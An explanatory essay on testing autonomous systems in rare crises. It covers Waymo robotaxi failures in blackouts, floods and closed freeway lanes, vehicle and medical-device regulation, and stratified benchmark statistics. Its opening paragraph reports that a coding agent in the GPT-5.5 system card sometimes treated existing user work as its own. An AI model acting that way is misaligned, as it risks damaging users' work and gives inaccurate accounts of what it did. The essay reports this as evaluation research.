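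The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained coding agents to undo their own changes without damaging simulated user work. GPT-5.5 did significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on tests of this skill. But when OpenAI had both models continue real coding sessions from inside the company, with simulated tool responses, GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often. Among other things, it was more likely to treat existing work as its own, which is close to the mistake the training was meant to prevent. Nearly all the cases were minor, and the rate of serious ones was 0.01% for both models.

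## Waymo's robotaxis in blackouts and floods, 2025 to 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and prepared tests, but Waymo's robotaxis have met real crises on public roads, including a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 and a flood in San Antonio in April 2026. Between those events, the company presented a simulator that can generate a flooded street.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

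A fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco that Saturday, and traffic lights went out across the city. Cyprus Mail reported that Waymo cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo's driving software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But it sometimes also asks a person at the company to confirm its choice, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. When city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

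The 7,000 crossings are less reassuring than they sound, because a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes and then crossed safely would presumably count as a success. Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the number of people answering them, the waiting times and the number of stalled cars.

### Why one car passes and the fleet fails

In a blackout, all the cars share the same staff, so each car's wait for confirmation depends on how many others are asking. A test with a single car would miss this. If a tester switched off the traffic lights at one junction and sent one car through, it would stop, ask for confirmation, get an answer within half a minute and cross. The car could pass this test 7,000 times in a row, because the staff would have nothing else to do each time.

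The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty people answer requests, and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. A moving car in the dark part of the city reaches a dead signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at 40% of them, which makes 0.2 requests a minute. If 300 cars are in the area, they send 60 requests a minute at first, and a queue forms. The queue stops growing when enough cars are stuck in it, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With M cars still moving, this happens when

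0.2 × M = 40

so M is 200, and the other 100 cars are standing still. At 40 answers a minute, each of them waits 100/40 = 2.5 minutes. The table gives the result for other fleet sizes and for cars that ask half as often.

| Cars in the dark area | Share of dark signals where a car asks | Cars waiting for an answer | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0 or 1 | 30 seconds |
| 30 | 40% | about 3 | 30 seconds |
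| 300 | 40% | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 600 | 40% | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 20% | about 14 | about 30 seconds |
| 600 | 20% | 200 | 5 minutes |

With 30 cars, nobody would notice a problem. If the fleet doubles from 300 to 600 without added staff, all 300 extra cars end up waiting. This fits Waymo's explanation that it introduced the checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. By late 2025, Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area, according to CBT News' *Waymo launches first U.S. driverless freeway rides in major cities*. A real blackout would be worse than the example because a stopped car holds up the traffic behind it.

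To find this failure in advance, a test would have to include the whole fleet and a realistic number of staff, and its pass criteria would have to limit waiting times as well as collisions. More single-car runs would not help, and the 3/n bound would not apply, because cars in the same blackout do not fail independently.

Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, told reporters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. In the example, 30 people could answer 60 requests a minute, which would prevent a lasting queue for 300 cars but not for 600.

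### Waymo's update and its simulated flood

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that Waymo announced a fleet-wide update on 23 December. The update gives the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. In the example, halving the requests per signal cuts the number of waiting cars from 100 to about 14.

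Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution, and with fewer of them, people also have fewer chances to correct a bad decision. A fair test of the update would count mistakes at dark junctions as well as delays. The company's account includes no figures for either.

In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates what a car's cameras and lidar (laser scanner) would record in an imagined scene. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos, so it can create scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. Engineers can describe the weather in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or make the car drive differently than it did in a recording. They can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. The published examples include a tornado, a fire, an elephant, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture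 floating in the water.

Such a tool could be very useful for enrichment. Waymo claims it creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark". But in the announcement, Waymo doesn't say which scenes it uses for training or which ones new software must pass before release. It also describes only what the sensors would record, not what moving water does to a car. The examples show the surroundings of one car at a time, without the remote staff, so they could not have revealed December's backlog.

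### The car that detected the water

In early April 2026, an empty Waymo car became stranded in a flood near McCullough Avenue in San Antonio (Texas Public Radio, 2026). On the night of 20 April, floodwater washed another empty Waymo car off the road in the city (Government Technology, *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*). It was recovered from Salado Creek days later (KSAT, *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*, 2026).

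Waymo described the incident in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo said that on faster roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane. The recall covered all 3,791 of its driving systems in vehicles capable of driving without a person.

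The car had enough information about the flood to be cautious but chose the wrong action, so more training images of flooded streets might not have helped. PlanT 2.0 made a similar mistake at blocked roads in the Fail2Drive tests.

Waymo left blank the form's space for the cause of the defect, so outsiders can't tell whether a learned policy or a hand-written rule made the decision. Adding floods to the training data would correct the decision only if a learned policy made it.

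Waymo's published flood scene also involved slower driving, since it was set in a cul-de-sac, whereas the recall concerns faster roads. Software that handled that scene perfectly could still have failed in San Antonio. Waymo may also have simulated floods on fast roads without publishing them.

### Operating limits instead of a remedy

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its cars at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Its safety board decided on the recall four days later.

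These limits make it less likely that a car meets a flood, but they don't change what the car does if it meets one. The rate of flood failures is the product of two probabilities:

P(failure) = P(meeting a flood) × P(failure, given a flood)

If the limits keep cars away from nine out of ten floods, they reduce flood failures by 90%. But a car that still reaches a flood is as likely to drive into it as before, so a test made up only of flooded roads would show no improvement.

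In May, a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, although every car had received the interim limits by then. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions the incident, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports that service reopened before the end of the month. The limits may have failed because they relied partly on National Weather Service alerts and the street flooded before the agency issued a flash flood warning, according to CSBN News (2026), which cites TechCrunch. CSBN News is a minor site that relays other outlets' reporting, so this explanation needs confirmation, but any limit that depends on warnings can fail when flooding starts before the warning.

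The status of the final remedy is unclear. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), told Waymo that its report lacked the required description of a remedy and that it had to file an amended report. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that Waymo resumed rides in the city in September with faster weather alerts and software that it said was better at detecting and avoiding floodwater. Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Neither outlet identifies the new software as the final remedy. Better detection alone would not be enough, because the car in the April incident had detected the water.

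### A remedy for closed freeway lanes

Waymo completed a software remedy for another rare situation, closed freeway lanes, but the problem came back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The cars run the same software, so several can make the same mistake on the same day.

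The remedy made cars better at recognising freeway roadworks, gave roadworks more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. All of Waymo's driverless cars had it by 29 June. But eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, and three more cars entered closed freeway lanes on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report in Tiền Phong based on the NHTSA filings.

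California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways in other states too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall, filed on 19 November, covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

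The June software may have fixed only the layouts that had caused trouble, without teaching the cars to recognise closed lanes in general, which would be similar to benchmark overfitting. Or it may have made failures rarer without eliminating them. The incident counts aren't enough to tell which happened, because they don't include how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly before and after the update.

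A second recall, filed the same day, involved police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped correctly for an officer's signal. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car set off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its software to address this on 6 November. Police also directed traffic by hand in the December blackout, so a blackout test with only dark traffic lights would miss part of the problem.

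NHTSA is also investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations it is investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### San Francisco in July and November 2026

On the Fourth of July weekend, Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic jam after San Francisco's fireworks. Some apparently ran out of battery in the middle of the road, and workers needed several hours to clear them (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Two others caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody was hurt.

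The cars with empty batteries failed together, as they had in the December backlog. A single car with a low battery can normally drive to a charger or at least pull over, and would pass a test of whether it can. In a jam that lasts for hours, many cars may run low at once while none can leave the road.

On 18 November, downtown San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, nearly as much as it usually gets in the whole month. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet, but it still suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five cars were stuck on flooded streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes one that stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside. Remote operators needed half an hour to move it into the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day.

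Engadget reported that day that the cars seemed unable or unwilling to drive through the water, whereas the car in San Antonio had kept going. The difference could be due to the new software or to lower speeds, since the recall concerned only faster roads. Stopping is safer for the passenger than driving into deep water, but a car that stops in a junction during a storm can block an ambulance. A flood test that checked only whether the car kept out of deep water would pass some of these cars.

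Waymo suspended its Bay Area service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the next storm arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Keeping the cars in their depots is a sensible response to a forecast storm, but it provides no evidence about how they would have driven in it.

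### What Waymo has not published

Little is public about the scenarios that Waymo trains on. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, before the company opened freeway rides, it generated synthetic scenarios and varied its training examples by changing the car's behaviour, the actions of other road users and the surroundings. That description doesn't show whether any of the scenarios included closed lanes. The company's 2022 training study, which tested a research agent in simulation, doesn't show what went into the robotaxis' software.

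Waymo has not published which scenarios entered the robotaxis' training or release tests, so several explanations of the San Antonio accident remain possible:

- Waymo never trained the software on floods on fast roads.
- It did train on them, but the skill did not carry over from simulated water to real water.
- The software had a known weakness in floods, and the release test did not include them or gave them too little weight.

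Adding floods to the training set would address the first explanation, more realistic simulation the second, and a stricter test the third. Enrichment would have failed only if the second explanation is correct, and no public evidence favours it over the others.

In February Waymo could convincingly simulate a flooded street, and in April one of its cars detected a flood and drove into it. The ability to simulate a hazard is therefore not evidence that the controller can handle it. Evidence would come from testing the deployed software version in floods of different depths and at different speeds, including floods that its developers had not used for training or tuning.

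### An earthquake without a forecast

After the December blackout, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". He and Cummings also want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, Cyprus Mail reported. The queueing example supports that idea, since cars and staff that cope well in a small fleet can fail in a large one. California's regulators were looking into the outage, and the state's motor vehicle department was already drafting standards for remote drivers.

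In its published response to the outage, Waymo promised better information about power cuts, revised emergency procedures and more training for first responders, of whom it had already trained over 25,000. The response doesn't mention earthquakes. An earthquake could combine dark signals, blocked roads and police directing traffic by hand, and might also cut the connection between the cars and the remote staff. Waymo also couldn't take its cars off the streets in advance, as it did before the second November storm.

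Waymo can point to a strong overall crash record. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that, according to Waymo's own data, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles. The newspaper's later analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries. This is weaker evidence because it includes neither a rate per mile nor a comparison with human drivers.

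I think this record is consistent with the failures in blackouts and floods. Crash statistics mostly measure ordinary driving, and a car that stalls at a dark junction may block a street for an hour without causing a crash. The mileage also overstates the evidence about crises that hit a whole fleet at once. The 170 million miles include a very large number of separate trials for pedestrian crashes, but perhaps only one for city-wide blackouts. Even if the cars had handled that blackout perfectly, the evidence would be weak, because a fleet that fails in half of all blackouts has an even chance of getting through its first.

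## Who approves a new scenario: vehicle rules and medical-device change plans

Before a developer adds a flood like the one in San Antonio to a training set or a test, someone has to decide whether the simulated flood is realistic and what the car should do in it. If the water looks wrong, the car may learn to stop for puddles. Someone also has to decide whether developers may train on the scenario and whether the test must change.

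Regulators don't usually approve new scenarios one at a time. European authorities approve a type of vehicle and judge the scenarios as part of the evidence for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for changing a medical device's software before the manufacturer makes the change.

### The new UN rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It voted on the same rules under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so one authority's judgement of a car's scenarios applies in all those countries. The 1998 agreement, which includes the US, China and Canada, has no mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted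 for self-driving cars*.

UN Regulation 185, the version for the 1958 agreement, should take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, would have to object within six months to stop it.

Manufacturers will have to show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that their system drives at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the regulations rely more on audits, in-service reports and a safety case (a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough) than on fixed tests.

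Much of the evidence therefore comes from scenarios that the manufacturer chose. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards organisation, proposed a procedure for filling gaps in this evidence, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The assessor would tell the manufacturer which scenarios were missing and request more evidence under an agreed protocol. This is fair to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer could then train on those scenarios before producing the evidence. The proposal would partly offset this by letting the assessor vary the conditions of scenarios the manufacturer had already tested.

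Much of the practical detail is unsettled. A document on interpreting the rules was before the forum at its November 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain has pointed out that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no matching instructions for assessing them, and a workshop on applying the rules first met in October, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the US, NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance for automated driving.

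### How the EU catalogues scenarios

The EU already has binding rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in defined areas or on fixed routes, as well as automated parking. It sorts scenarios into three kinds:

- Nominal scenarios are foreseeable and uncritical, such as a car ahead slowing down.
- Critical scenarios include very improbable events and conditions that the system handles badly, such as heavy rain or a lost connection.
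- Failure scenarios begin with a fault in the vehicle or its driving system.

A minimum set covers common situations such as lane changes, junctions, cut-ins and crossing pedestrians. For some of these, the regulation defines correct behaviour exactly. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed difference, β is the car's maximum braking, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a car with seated, belted passengers, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the limit is 1.16 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. The rule therefore separates avoidable collisions from unavoidable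 ones, much as ScenePilot does in training.

The minimum set contains no flood scenario and no such formula for water depth. Manufacturers must add other critical situations that are reasonably foreseeable. They start from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system was designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Experts can then work out what might go wrong, or engineers can search recorded data. The regulation suggests combining objects with events to produce scenarios, such as an animal standing in the lane or a shopping trolley rolling into it.

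Manufacturers must document their method and support their assumptions with evidence, such as accident data. They shouldn't limit the values they choose for critical scenarios to those in existing databases. This rule is sensible for crises because an event like the Iberian blackout has no precedent in the records.

If a vehicle depends on remote staff, the scenarios must also include failures of that support. A blackout that overwhelms the staff seems to qualify, but the rule doesn't mention testing a whole fleet at once.

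A manufacturer could exclude flooded roads from the design domain, and the required tests would then leave them out. But the car could still come across one, so the authority must also check what the car does when it reaches the edge of its domain.

### Who judges the scenarios

Manufacturers carry out most of the tests, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the Commission's research centre. The authority checks whether the evidence is correct and complete, then chooses which tests to run itself or watch. It must include some physical tests but can decide how many. It can also request more scenarios within the design domain.

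The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is no riskier than a human-driven one, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a good average can't compensate for failures in floods. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative overall target. By the 3/n bound, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this by driving alone. No company could do this before its first approval, so the authority has to rely heavily on the manufacturer's analysis and simulations, which it spot-checks.

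For automated parking, the rules now give the authority more control. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the authority sets the pass criteria, and manufacturers must run any additional scenario it requests within the design domain. But the manufacturer still specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If the manufacturer chose a figure the size of a six-year-old, the standard tests would not show whether the car stops for a toddler. The authority would have to notice the gap and request a test with a smaller one.

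### From an incident report to a new scenario

Under the 2022 regulation, manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay if someone needs medical treatment after a collision, or if the damage exceeds a threshold. They must also report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios once a year. If a manufacturer has modified the vehicle to remove an unreasonable risk, it must report within one month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated.

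These reports go to the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission. The reporting rules don't require anyone to inform other manufacturers or to add the scenario to the minimum set, and adding it requires an amendment to the regulation. One company could fix how its cars respond to flooded underpasses while a competitor's cars continued to drive into them. An authority that had read the report could ask the competitor for the same test, but would not have to.

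Waiting for accidents is also a slow way to discover scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission has proposed tracking warning signs such as near-misses under the UN rules. In a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead rated a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Such a measure would not detect a car driving alone into deep water, because there is no vehicle ahead.

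### The FDA's change plans

A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its marketing application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes the plan covers without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

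A plan has three parts, which Vecchione outlines in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The first describes the changes the manufacturer plans, such as retraining the software on data from more hospitals. The second is a protocol for developing, validating and introducing those changes, including data collection, retraining and testing. The third assesses the effects of the changes, including new risks. For example, retraining that helps one group of patients could make the device less accurate for others.

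Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* advises companies to identify foreseeable updates in advance and carry them out exactly as planned. The main difficulty for rare crises is that a company can only plan for a change it has thought of. A plan to improve performance "in any patient group" would cover more surprises, but it would give the FDA little to assess.

A protocol also has to protect the test data to keep the results valid. All the records from one patient should go in either the training set or the test set, just as Lu and colleagues kept each vehicle's recordings from one day together. The protocol should also say whether the company may test on the same patients again after a failure, since reuse can lead to benchmark overfitting.

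### A flooded underpass and a rare patient group

Suppose a driverless shuttle in an EU city drives into a flooded underpass, and an insulin pump in the US gives several patients too much insulin. Both use learned controllers. The patients have had their pancreas removed, so they lack glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. This makes an overdose especially dangerous for them. The pump is authorised for such patients, but its controller's training data included hardly any of them.

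The shuttle company notifies the authority if the damage is serious enough. Its engineers recreate the underpass in a simulator and generate other floods with different depths and approach speeds. They have to show that the simulated water matches physical tests, because the controller would learn the wrong response if deep water looked shallow. They also have to define the correct response, which is to stop before the water where possible, without blocking a junction. The authority reviews these choices as part of the evidence for the vehicle.

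The EU rules for generating scenarios and varying test conditions do not restrict which scenarios a manufacturer may use for training, so the company may train on flood scenarios it creates itself. The authority can then ask for a flood test on a track and choose the depth and speed. The company may use simulation as supporting evidence, but not to replace the physical tests the regulation requires.

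For the pump, the next step depends on the change plan the company wrote before the incident. If the plan covers retraining for patient groups with poor results, the company can collect data, retrain and release the update under the protocol. If it covers only a new glucose sensor, the company may need to submit a new application for this change.

Suppose the plan does cover the change, and the company finds 60 such patients willing to share their data. The protocol requires 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of patients in the group will receive a dangerous dose. By the 3/n bound, that takes about 60 test patients with no failures, which leaves nobody for training. If the company trains on 40 and tests on 20, a perfect result would show only that the failure rate is below about 15%. The company could recruit more patients, or train on simulated patients and save the real ones for the test.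 Lowering the requirement after seeing the numbers would defeat the purpose of the plan.

The updated test should also include ordinary patients, in case retraining made the pump worse for them, just as it made the network controllers worse in ordinary conditions. The shuttle's test should include dry roads for the same reason.

The two systems protect against different kinds of cheating or self-deception. The FDA sees the protocol before the results exist, so the company can't pick a pass rule that suits its update. The vehicle authority can choose test conditions after the company has trained the software, which prevents the company from tuning the software to them. I think a good system would fix the pass rules before there are results and choose the test cases after training.

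The vehicle rules may move closer to the FDA's approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how manufacturers manage their AI, including their data, testing and changes, so that each model update doesn't need a new approval. That would speed up a flood fix. But the proposal relies on organisational processes rather than technical requirements, so an authority might approve a sound process without seeing how the retrained vehicle handles water.

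### Public and secret scenarios

Publishing scenarios lets outsiders find mistakes. A hydrologist could object that a test flood has an unrealistic current, and a fire service could point out that the required stopping place blocks its access. Publication also lets manufacturers know what they have to achieve, and gives new companies the same information as established ones.

Publishing the tests also lets developers tune to them. The EU's parking rules, for example, list eight places where an object may lie in the car's path, including the first metre of a ramp's constant slope. A developer could train mainly on those eight places. Similarly, entrants in the 2026 power-grid competition could see from its published rules how to prevent most attacks by keeping a line disconnected.

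Secret scenarios prevent this, but a manufacturer that fails one can't easily argue that the scenario was unrealistic or the pass rule wrong. The public can't check whether the test was too easy, either. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a physical test, because the car's cameras record the scenario and the manufacturer can add it to training after one run.

The EU rules publish the minimum test scenarios, and the authority defines the combinations of speed, target, road curvature and other conditions. The rules do not provide for a secret set of scenarios or conditions. The authority must record its choices so that someone else can repeat the test, and this record gives the manufacturer a basis for challenging the result. How much of the test remains a surprise to the manufacturer depends on the authority. Ciuffo and colleagues describe the authority's role as agreeing on the selection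 of test conditions, and a manufacturer that agrees to them in advance can prepare for them.

Choosing the test conditions late can reveal failures even if the scenario class is public. Suppose a flood test has six depths, five approach speeds, three light levels and four traffic situations, and a shuttle fails in 72 of the 360 combinations, or 20%. If the authority publishes the ten combinations it will use, the company can make sure the shuttle passes them. But if it draws ten at random after the company has submitted its final software, the shuttle has only about a 10% chance of passing them all.

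A random draw from known floods still can't show how the shuttle handles something nobody listed. To test that, the authority needs at least one held-out class of scenario that it reveals only when the test begins. Independent experts bound to secrecy could check beforehand that the scenario is realistic and the required behaviour reasonable. After the test, the authority could publish the scenario and its reasoning, let the manufacturer appeal, and replace the class for the next applicant. This would be expensive, since every replacement takes experts' time and perhaps a new track layout. The first manufacturer to fail would also have had no chance to object in advance.

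Most of the information hidden from the public in the EU system belongs to the manufacturers. A manufacturer can keep the analysis behind a vehicle's safety case confidential, as long as the authority can inspect it. An authority could still publish a short description of each new scenario from the in-service reports without revealing how the software works. Other manufacturers could then train their controllers on the flooded underpass, and the authority could test those controllers on floods it had not described.

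## How to build and read a benchmark stratified by crisis type

A single average over hundreds of crisis runs can rank two controllers in the wrong order, as the comparison of two controllers on two tests showed. Scoring each crisis type, or stratum, separately avoids this, but only if each stratum has enough runs and nobody has tuned the controller to the test scenarios.

### How the cases divided their tests

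| Case | Division of the test | What the division can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's training study | Ten buckets of predicted difficulty | Hazards that the difficulty model can't detect |
| COSTER | Ordinary recordings and a hard fifth, chosen by an independent score | Which kind of danger caused a failure |
| Fail2Drive | 17 classes by cause, in four groups by correct response | Differences between single classes, which have about six routes each |
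| ReGuard | Normal traces and scenarios from several searches | Which network condition caused the loss |
| BENCH2ROBUST | No faults, faults, and faults with alternative tools | Whether the agent hands over impossible tasks |
| 2020 power-grid competition | None, only an average over 24 weeks | Which attacks or weeks caused the blackouts |

Predicted difficulty is an easy way to divide millions of recordings, but a difficulty score doesn't identify what the developer needs to fix. Bronstein and colleagues also used predicted difficulty to build a separate test of 10,000 segments from the hardest 1%. Their random sample of 20,000 segments would contain only about 200 segments that hard.

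Dividing a benchmark by cause can reveal weaknesses that an average conceals. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) scored eight CARLA planners on each type of scenario. CaRL scored 100 when leaving a parking space but 18 when turning left at traffic lights, while Diffusion-Planner scored 1.5 when leaving a parking space and 100 on the left turn. Their averages over these two types, 59 and 51, don't show that each planner does very badly on the type where the other scores 100.

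For most purposes I would divide by cause first, then by difficulty within each cause if there are enough scenarios. A developer can also look up how often a cause occurs, such as how often a road floods.

Rarity and difficulty need separate labels, because rare scenarios are not always hard. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tested a driving planner that shortens its path when a reasoning model reports little free road ahead. On a test called navtest, this change raised the score by 3.7 points in the 344 hard scenes, where the original planner failed, and lowered it by 2.1 points in all the others. Hard scenes make up about 3% of navtest, so the average fell by 1.9 points. If both effects stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.4 points on a test with 29% hard scenes and would rise on one with more than 36%.

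### Strata and held-out classes

A developer should write down the strata before training and define them by facts about the scenario, such as "standing water at least 20 cm deep across every lane". If a definition depends on what the controller did, the same scenario can fall into different strata for different controllers. Each scenario must also belong to exactly one stratum, or the shares won't add up to one. A dark junction where a police officer directs traffic therefore needs either a rule that assigns it to one cause or a stratum for combined causes.

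Held-out classes need stricter rules:

- The developer chooses them before training and keeps their objects and recordings out of it too.
- The old controller runs on them too, because a new class may simply be easier than the others.
- Once anyone has changed the controller in response to a failure in a held-out class, the class counts as tuning material, and a new one takes its place. Fail2Drive lost its held-out status for ROSE-Drive in this way.

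Testing on one or two held-out classes gives little information about crises in general, however many runs each class gets. Suppose a controller's failure rate varies between classes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average over k classes then has a standard error of 20/√k points, which is about 14 for two classes and 5 for seventeen.

But a developer may not want to leave seventeen kinds of crisis out of the training of a controller that will go into service. The developer can instead train several versions, leaving a different class out of each, and test each version on its missing class. The final controller can then be trained on every class. The tests show how well the training method generalises, but they don't test the final controller itself, and they require one training run per class.

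### Checking that a scenario can be solved

An unavoidable crash adds the same failure to every controller's score. Gerstenecker and colleagues used their rule-based driver to rule out such crashes. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts planner failures in scenarios where braking avoids the collision. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in these scenarios than in the unedited versions. The extra failures are due to the planners, since braking would have prevented the collisions.

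If a rule-based driver with perfect information passes a scenario, a solution exists, but a car with cameras may not see the hazard in time. The check should therefore also record when the hazard becomes visible. The rule-based driver may fail a solvable scenario because it lacks the right rule, so a person should review the scenarios it fails before anyone removes them. The reviewer should not know which learned controllers passed.

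An impossible task can still be a good test if the pass rule rewards the right response, such as handing a customer over to a person.

### The stratified estimate

Let W_h be the share of stratum h in real operation, n_h the number of test runs in it, and f̂_h the fraction of those runs that failed. The estimated overall failure rate is

f̂ = Σ W_h · f̂_h

and its variance is

Var(f̂) = Σ W_h² · f_h(1 − f_h) / n_h

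where f_h is the true failure rate in the stratum. The variance formula assumes independent runs, drawn at random within each stratum. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h · √(f_h(1 − f_h)).

Controller B from the opening example fails in 1.2% of ordinary scenarios and 15% of crises, and crises make up 0.1% of operation. The two products are:

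- ordinary scenarios: 0.999 × √(0.012 × 0.988) = 0.1088
- crises: 0.001 × √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.00036

Crises therefore get 0.00036/(0.1088 + 0.00036), or 0.33%, of the runs, which is 33 out of 10,000. The table compares this with other ways to divide the runs. Its 95% margins of error are in percentage points and are only rough for 10 and 33 runs.

| Crisis runs | Ordinary runs | Margin for the crisis rate | Margin for the overall rate |
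|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the share in operation) | 9,990 | ±22 | ±0.21 |
| 33 (best for the overall rate) | 9,967 | ±12 | ±0.21 |
| 544 | 9,456 | ±3 | ±0.22 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | ±1 | ±0.30 |

With 33 crisis runs, the developer would know only that B fails in 3% to 27% of crises. Reducing the margin of error to 3 percentage points takes about 540 crisis runs, which barely affects the precision of the overall rate. The allocation that best estimates the overall rate is therefore a poor choice for a safety test, and each crisis stratum needs its own minimum number of runs.

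The minimum applies to every class the developer wants to score separately. Ten classes with 544 runs each would use 5,440 of the 10,000 runs, and the margin for the overall rate would still be only about 0.32 points. If the failure rate is unknown, the safe assumption is 50%, which raises the minimum from 544 to about 1,070 runs per class. A small pilot can show whether that many are necessary.

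Repeating a scenario adds less information than running a new one. Suppose the 544 runs consist of four repeats of each of 136 scenarios, and the results of the repeats have a correlation of 0.9. They are then equivalent to 544/(1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 147, independent runs, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to almost 6. To account for this, *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* first averages the runs of each scenario, then computes its intervals from groups of related scenarios.

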